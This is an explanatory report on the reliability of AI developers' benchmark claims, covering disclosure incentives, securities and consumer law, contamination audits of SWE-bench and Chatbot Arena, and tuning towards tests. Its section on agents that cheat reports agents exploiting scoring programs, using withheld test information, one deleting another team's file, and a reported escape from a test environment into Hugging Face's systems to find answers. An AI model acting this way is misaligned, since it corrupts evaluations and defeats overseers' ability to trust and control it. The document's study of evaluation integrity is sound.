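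*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by developers as common. One remedy that follows from the theory is to require developers to disclose which tests they ran, even if they withhold the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which developers state whether they evaluated earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic reasons limited publication. It also suggests that developers register their plans in advance in a coded form that outsiders can verify later. Outsiders could then tell a developer that withheld a bad score from one that never ran the test.

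### What discourages exaggeration

Customers are the most direct check on developers' claims. A business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, and firms like Valentine's try nearly every major release on their own problems. But customers learn only how a model does on their own work. If it disappoints them, they can't tell whether the developer cheated, the benchmark measured something else, or their own prompts were bad. They also find out late. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that investors and the media rely on published evaluation results too, and they react on the day of the launch.

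Rivals and independent researchers can rerun public benchmarks, and *GardenBench* notes that outsiders have got lower scores than developers reported on some of them. Such a gap justifies questions, though different scaffolds can produce one without any dishonesty. Rivals have the skill and money to expose an exaggeration, but a rival that chooses its own benchmarks carefully has little to gain from a public argument about selection.

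Many employees see the results before publication, and some eventually talk. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers, which is a separate charge from training on test data. Disclosures like this can come late. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and LeCun spoke after leaving the company. Employees may also risk money by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

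The most detailed inside account of safeguards came in a reply to Valentine from an employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The employee wrote that the company takes cheating very seriously and has several safeguards to keep test data out of training data. This is difficult because research papers and blog posts often reproduce benchmark questions without labelling them. In 2024, outsiders alleged contamination, citing as evidence a canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark designers put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. The employee then read the internal documents on prevention, spoke to the lead engineer and discussed the matter with other executives.

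The employee did not work directly on pretraining and had an obvious interest in defending the company, but the account includes admissions that a simple denial would have left out. The employee said that some benchmarks might well be contaminated by accident, and that Google DeepMind does "hill climb" on prominent benchmarks, which means that its researchers keep adjusting a model and retain the changes that raise the score. The employee thought this had probably led to some overfitting, at Google and elsewhere, and that most benchmarks were no longer a good guide to usefulness. If the account is accurate, Valentine was right about the weakness of the scores but wrong about deliberate fraud, at least at Google. Hill climbing can raise a score faster than the ability it should measure even when everyone involved follows the rules.

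Companies also have reasons to publish bad news. Smith's lecture cites research on company forecasts which found that disclosure models can't explain how often managers announce disappointing figures. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out later. In AI, OpenAI's loss chart showed almost three years of nearly flat pretraining progress at the company, although it ended with a steep improvement that OpenAI had good reason to advertise.

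### Reasons to withhold good results

A result can be too useful to competitors to publish. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the disclosure model in 1983. If publishing costs the seller c, the threshold T satisfies:

T − c = average quality of the products below T

If quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average quality below the publication threshold T is T/2, so T = 2c, where c is the cost of publishing. At a cost of 0.1, sellers withhold only the bottom fifth of results. At 0.3, they withhold everything below 0.6, including many above-average products, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes at all. Silence is much weaker evidence of a bad result when the seller's cost of publishing is high.

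Smith adds that how much disclosure hurts a seller depends on whether its good news is also good news for competitors. News that a company has pulled ahead may discourage them, but news of an opportunity that anyone could exploit will attract them. A benchmark score mostly shows that a company is ahead, while a training method is something competitors can use, which helps explain why developers advertise scores and conceal methods. When OpenAI released o1, it published impressive results but hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Anthropic gave a similar reason for cutting METR's report. Results from unreleased models can convey both kinds of news, since a high score also shows competitors that a goal is within reach.

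### Reasons to look weaker

Most large developers have published safety policies that set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises extra precautions. Evidence of the same skill can therefore help or hurt the developer. A developer can advertise a model's ability to find flaws in software at launch, but the same ability in a threshold test may delay the release or restrict who can use the model.

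A developer can keep a dangerous-capability score low without falsifying anything by making little effort to elicit the capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks and found that many gave only basic information about elicitation, so readers couldn't judge whether the scores were close to the models' real limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, describes another method, reporting results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. Such a model scores badly because it refuses dangerous questions, but anyone who gets around the safeguards can still use its knowledge.

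Developers also write their own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. An update may clarify, tighten or loosen a threshold, so readers need to compare the old and new wording before drawing conclusions from a claim that a model is below it.

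Developers also have commercial incentives to be selective about what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* observes that capability results help to sell a model, while reports of its risks could lead to lawsuits. Only four of the 13 companies it assessed tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, because sample questions about weapons could help someone build one. But readers can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding details for security or out of embarrassment, and the same ambiguity protects sellers who stay silent in Dye's model.

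Laws that apply only above a fixed threshold give companies another reason to stay below it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a California law discussed below uses 10^26. The same incentive is behind Kaplan's warning that developers could make their pretraining loss look worse under a legal limit.

A sceptical reader should therefore assume that coding and mathematics scores in a launch announcement are more likely to be too high than too low, and that scores for weapons knowledge or autonomous action in a safety report are more likely to be too low.

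### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

Some critics think that developers exaggerate danger rather than hide it, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. This charge became prominent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, agreed with him and put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade.

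Richard Seymour's response in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model has no goals of its own, and that the extinction story depends on treating regular patterns in its output as purposes that could cause further purposes. He says the industry has reason to spread this story because a technology that could destroy everyone seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. In his view, the danger also excuses the people who build the technology, since they can say that reckless companies will go ahead if conscientious ones hold back. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger both believe what they say.

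Ball and Jones go further. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Jones, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for a British campaign group, suspects that companies use such warnings to distract from everyday harms and to win regulations that burden their competitors. Yet Jones also describes AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as serious risks. The day after Seymour's essay appeared, Leigh Phillips argued in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the left should not dismiss the dangers as hype.

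In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives three reasons for thinking all these accusations false. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Second, company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Third, Alexander says it would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot.

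Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that executives invented the danger to sell shares. He presents Geoffrey Hinton as independent, but Hinton worked at Google until he began to campaign in 2023, so that example is weaker than Alexander suggests. The survey and Amodei's history don't depend on it. However, Alexander's first two arguments are about whether the warnings are sincere, which Seymour had already conceded, and a company can benefit from a warning that its staff believe. Whether it does depends on how customers and investors respond. The industry grew during years of warnings, but its products also improved over those years, so the growth doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

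In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering, which describes the company to potential shareholders. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 94 of its roughly 300 pages set out risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). If warnings of danger attract investors, such a long section could serve as advertising.

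A more ordinary explanation for the length is that companies are much harder to sue over risks they have warned investors about, so their lawyers include everything. The tone suggests that Anthropic did not regard the danger as a selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Nolan also reports a warning that Anthropic could lose customers over its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that a reputation for caution can be expensive, though it is not a test of extinction warnings.

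When judging progress, the type of warning matters more than the motive behind it. In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for general release. That is a claim about what a particular model can do, so outsiders with access can test it, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from making it. A forecast that AI may cause extinction within ten years is not evidence of any current model's abilities.

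### Whether the law compels honesty

The United States has no statute on AI benchmarks, but its general bans on deception apply to them, so Valentine was wrong that almost nothing in law discourages false claims. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with the sale of securities. It covers private companies as well as listed ones, so a start-up that raises money with an invented score breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

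The authorities have used these powers against exaggerated claims about AI:

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities alleged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used clients' data to help choose investments | It had no such system | SEC settlement in 2024, with a $225,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | Its voice system removed the need for human order-takers | Most orders still needed human help | SEC order in 2025, with no penalty |
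| Nate | AI completed online purchases automatically | Almost none were automatic, and contractors did the work | SEC and criminal fraud charges against the founder in 2025 |
| Workado | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% | FTC order in 2025 |

Workado's case is the closest to a dispute about benchmarks. The FTC alleged that the company built its detector for academic writing, then advertised the accuracy figure as if it applied to all kinds of text. A developer does something similar when it presents a score on a narrow test as a measure of general ability. But none of the four cases involved a frontier model or training on test questions, and in three of them the product barely did what the company advertised, which is much easier to prove than a few points of exaggeration about a real ability.

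The law also allows vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because courts assume that no reasonable person relies on a boast such as "our most impressive model yet". In a 2023 ruling on the online lender Upstart, a federal court in Ohio held that calling the company's AI "fairly magical" was puffery, but allowed investors to sue over the more specific claim that it had a significant advantage over traditional credit scoring. A benchmark score is specific enough to create legal risk, but statements that a model reasons like an expert or feels like a colleague probably aren't.

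Valentine expected a developer that had trained on the test to defend itself by saying that the model really did get the published score, but that is not a complete defence. Securities and consumer law also cover half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead by omitting something important. Publishing a score without disclosing that the model had seen the answers could well qualify. To prove securities fraud, investors would have to show that the company knew about the contamination or was reckless, that the score mattered to them, and that they lost money because of it. The evidence would be in training data that only the developer holds. Valentine's description of the law was too strong, but he was close to right about the practical risk of punishment in March 2025.

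California has since passed a law specifically for frontier developers, SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. This duty directly addresses Dye's problem, because readers no longer have to wonder whether a large developer made an assessment.

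The ban doesn't cover coding scores or other ordinary benchmarks. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it mainly applies to developers that knowingly play down a danger, though in principle it could also apply to one that knowingly invented a danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The law as passed applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so the law may not cover statements about some of the most capable models on the market.

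### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Preparing to sell shares to the public at first limited what Anthropic could say. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing in June under a rule that permits little more than a notice, and the announcement did not give a price or a number of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed in October, and trading began on 19 November.

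Investors who buy shares issued under a registration statement can recover losses from the company if the document contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This rule is much stricter than ordinary fraud law, so the prospectus is a more reliable source than a launch post for the facts it covers. The SEC does not verify those facts, however, and the filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy.

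Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish regular reports that its chief executive and finance chief personally certify. Investors can also sue more easily over its other public statements. Courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so investors in a class action don't each have to prove that they read a particular announcement. If the price falls when the truth comes out, the fall provides a measure of the damage. A false benchmark score in a launch post is therefore a greater legal risk to Anthropic than it was before November, if the score was important enough to move the share price.

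None of this requires Anthropic to publish a bad score. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that Rule 10b-5 prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. The new rules make published figures more trustworthy, but Anthropic can still largely choose which ones to publish. They may also increase the temptation to be selective, because a weak release now affects the share price within hours. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models had lost ground to competitors' in practical quality. Ordinary shareholders can do little to force more candour by voting, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

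Other developers' experience suggests that a stock market listing may only slightly improve the reliability of reported model results. Google's parent company has been listed since 2004, and its AI laboratory still tunes its models to raise their scores on prominent benchmarks. Meta had been listed for almost 13 years when it released Llama 4 with results that LeCun later called fudged.

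## Audits of benchmarks for contamination, selection and cheating

A developer can mislead readers with a benchmark score that nobody falsified. The training data may have included the answers, or the developer may have tested many versions of the model and published only the highest score, which was partly luck. Since 2024, researchers, including some who work for developers, have measured how large these errors are.

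### Fresh questions of equal difficulty

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions as hard as the published ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 90% on the published questions and 82% on the new ones, the extra eight points on the published set probably came from having seen it before. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard.

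For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 problems, without any help from AI, that were similar to those in GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems OpenAI published in 2021. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

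Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and most versions of the Phi and Mistral models showed a gap. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed almost none, but their training data may still have included the old problems. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

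### What became of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination should matter more on hard tasks, where a model can recall answers it couldn't work out. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from public software projects, whose bug reports and human-written fixes are on the web. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers remove the bad tasks, which left the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress seemed to have stalled, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

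OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts much of the blame for failed tasks on the benchmark. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task didn't request. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were therefore flawed, so a model without inside knowledge or lucky guesses would score at most about 84%.

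OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, with 15 turns to elicit memorized material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened, so the test shows that contamination occurred but does not measure its effect on scores.

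The two faults also interact, because a test that requires a name the model couldn't guess rewards it for remembering that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

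In April 2026, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote in an online discussion of OpenAI's *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that an Anthropic model had scored 93.9% on the benchmark. He called the benchmark saturated and pointed to its successors. That score means the model solved about 470 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 that OpenAI had not found flawed, it must also have passed about 50 of the 82 flawed ones. The model may have correctly guessed some of the names the tests require, and OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly, but memorization is an obvious possible explanation.

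OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. The highest score possible without cheating would then be between 76% and 85%, about where the leading score already was. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro earlier because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

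Memorizing solutions raises models' benchmark scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them and make progress look slower. The stall in SWE-bench Verified scores in late 2025 was therefore poor evidence that models had stopped getting better at programming.

### Disguising the software

OpenAI's questioning did not establish how many points models gain from memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated this by disguising the software in SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files, functions and classes throughout, so that a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did. They checked the code changes by running the projects' tests to confirm that the software still worked and still had the bug.

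| Model | Original software | Disguised software | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The figures for the Gemini model cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may explain why its drop is the largest. For the other three models, the new names caused most of the drop, and rewording the bug report lowered scores by two points at most. The agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps finding their way around the code. On one task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and produced the same fix.

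The drops in the table probably overstate how much these models' scores depend on memorised answers, although larger models may remember more. A model can score higher because it knows a popular program well, just as a programmer who has used Django for years finds the right file faster, and customers benefit from that familiarity. Strange names may also make code harder for anyone to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%. But the model solved only 19 tasks, so a loss in the same proportion as before would have been four or five, which chance could easily hide.

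Memorization also helps models answer questions about software. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped substantially when researchers told models to ignore what they already knew, and that some answers were nearly word-for-word copies from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The copied answers are better evidence of memorization, since nobody can verify that a model followed the instruction to ignore what it knew.

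### The best of 27

Selection can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the test. The clearest case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several data sets covering two million of these contests and found that a few developers could privately test many unannounced versions and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and it does not affect the arithmetic.

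Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each gets a limited number of votes, so the measured scores scatter around the true one. A 95% interval of plus or minus 20 points, roughly what Singh and colleagues had for their own models, means a standard deviation of about 10. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the highest of several scores will on average exceed the true one by this much:

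| Versions tested | Excess in standard deviations | Excess in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model several places up the table. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Their simulations suggest larger effects, but the paper's estimates differ. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 for twenty.

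In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If the standard deviation is 15 points for true quality and still 10 for voting noise, it is √(15² + 10²) = 18 for the measured scores. The best of 27 versions will score about 36 points above the average one. Of those points, 25 come from finding a better model and 11 from luck. Customers get the improvement only if the developer sells them the version it tested, which Singh and colleagues found the Arena did not guarantee.

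Reporting only the best of several versions can inflate a score on any benchmark. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard deviation from luck is at most 1.8 points, so picking the best of 27 equally good versions can raise the score by an average of up to 3.6 points. If the developer did this for every release, the trend would barely change because each score would be inflated by about the same amount.

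### Tuning towards a test without seeing the answers

The hill climbing that the Google DeepMind employee described to Dean Valentine is repeated selection, and the employee singled out the Arena as a benchmark where it had probably led to overfitting. Each round's gain comes partly from general ability and partly from a better fit to that one test, such as to the topics that come up most often or the answer length that voters prefer. Over dozens of rounds, the gains from fitting the test can become large.

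Developers receive the prompts that Arena users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. To measure the effect of training on Arena data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training material that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts chosen from the Arena, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

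| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. An AI model judged the ArenaHard contests, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is far too large for judging errors to explain.

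Tuning a model for a benchmark differs from fraud because the developer makes no false statement and does not train on the answers. The model earns its score on questions it has not seen, much as a pupil does after practising on past papers, and the researchers may believe that it has improved in general. Some of the improvement does carry over to other tasks. For example, a model that learns to read the surrounding code before editing will do better both on SWE-bench and at work. Tuning does harm when readers take the score as a measure of how well the model does everything else.

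In 2024, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and two colleagues gave older and newer models the same extra training on the kind of task in a test, then compared them. On two popular benchmarks, most of the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with equal computation disappeared. These were fairly small open models, so the result doesn't transfer directly to frontier models, but it shows that training for a test can look just like progress.

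### Agents that cheat

Programs usually score agent benchmarks, and an agent can sometimes exploit the scoring program instead of doing the task. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a Berkeley team used an agent to attack the scoring of eight benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on six, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last without solving a single task. The team set out to break the tests, so its success doesn't show that any published score was achieved this way.

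Ordinary models do cheat, though. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The American standards agency NIST searched the records of past test runs and found agents using information that the test should have kept from them, including on SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers confirmed each case, but NIST warned that its method could have missed others. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security evaluation.

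The security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of models in December 2026 as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios are private to keep them out of training data.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
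|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Subtracting these rates from a benchmark score would not correct it, because Gray Swan counts some behavior as cheating that would not earn points on most benchmarks. Its definition includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, for example, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates do make it less likely that the leading models owe their position to cheating, because OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

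Those seven models may behave worse when a task is too hard to solve honestly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Tasks of that length determine the newest time horizons, so an evaluator that misses the cheating will overstate those horizons.

### One right answer or sixteen

An accurate score can also mislead, because a model may be able to answer a question without doing so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 groups of four close variants. The Google researchers sampled six answers to each prompt from each of 18 models, then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly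 four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because it fails the same few prompts nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed, which users can learn to avoid, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes, which are harder to guard against.

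Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The study also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people attempted one prompt from each group, and a group stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of them succeeded. Even after that selection, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the leading models, and the study didn't test whether a person could get sixteen in a row right.

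The two columns also show different amounts of progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose by one point and the strict score by nine. Someone who looked only at the single-try score, which is the usual measure, would see a plateau and miss that the model had become noticeably more dependable.

### Evidence that the gains are real

If contamination or tuning explained most of the progress, newer models should lose their lead on questions that developers have never seen. Kagi, a search engine that lives on subscriptions, tests models on its own questions and says that none of them are online. One asks for the capital of Finland, but tells the model to reply "Oslo" if the name begins with H. In February 2025 the ranking of models without long reasoning was similar to those on better-known benchmarks:

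| Model | Kagi score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 42% |
| Mistral Large | 42% |

GPT-4.5 was far ahead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Memorised answers can't easily explain these leads. The results are weaker evidence about the size of the gains, because a fault that inflated every developer's public scores equally would leave the order unchanged. Testing a model over the internet also sends the private questions to its developer, so they don't stay entirely private.

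*Humanity's First Exam* is a stronger test for 2026. Its prompts were new, most of them remain private, and 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting the prompts. Claude Fable 5.2 still scored eight points higher than Fable 5.1 on a single try and 24 points higher on the strict measure. Anthropic may have worked on its models' ability to interpret images in the meantime, but that would be a real improvement.

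Models often keep their ranking even when their scores don't hold up. A 2019 study, which inspired the work by Zhang and colleagues, rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, including ImageNet. Models scored clearly lower on the new ImageNet pictures, but their order hardly changed. Hardt regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main thing that benchmarks can deliver. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) examined, among other subjects, whether rankings hold up elsewhere. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because he sees them as badly flawed, but repairable, and responsible for much of the field's progress.

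For language models, even the rankings may be unreliable. ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same pictures, whereas each developer now trains on its own secret data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* warns that a model can gain on its rivals just because it trained on more material that resembles the test. Training every model on the same test-like material before comparing them, as Hardt and his colleagues did, would reduce that advantage, but outsiders rarely have the access needed to train frontier models.

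### How much of the progress these faults could explain

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year, a gain of about 68 points. If familiarity with the software added 14 points (the largest drop that Chen and colleagues measured) to the later model's score and none to the earlier model's, it would explain about a fifth of the rise. The next rise, from 74.9% to 80.9%, is only 6 points, so familiarity could account for all of it.

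Cheating could have a similar effect on time horizons. If a model cheated in 16% of its successes on long tasks and would otherwise have failed, a 50% success rate should be 42%. On the curve that fits METR's results for GPT-5, this shortens the horizon by about a third. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is a one-off correction of about two months of progress.

The effect of tuning is harder to bound, because in the Cohere experiment it produced the entire gain on one test. A steep rise on a single benchmark that developers are known to target may therefore mean very little. But to produce the rise in a broad index, tuning would have to add about 14 points every year across dozens of tests, including new ones. It also would not explain why newer models do better on private questions.

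These faults can't explain most of the improvement since 2023, but they can easily explain the difference between two successive releases. Picking the best of many versions can add three points to a coding score, and memorisation can add more. A two-point gain over the previous model on a public benchmark is therefore almost no evidence about whether progress has slowed.

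## Developers' claims compared with later checks

Readers usually learn of an AI result from the company's announcement. If anyone outside the company checks it, they do so weeks or months later, when fewer people are paying attention. Outsiders have now checked several prominent announcements made since late 2024, and some held up much better than others.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built in 2024. Many of them would take a specialist hours or days. When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, its research head Mark Chen said that every model then on the market scored below 2% and that o3 could score above 25%. He said the o3 result depended on "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model use a great deal of computation on each answer. Nobody outside the company could run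 o3 yet.

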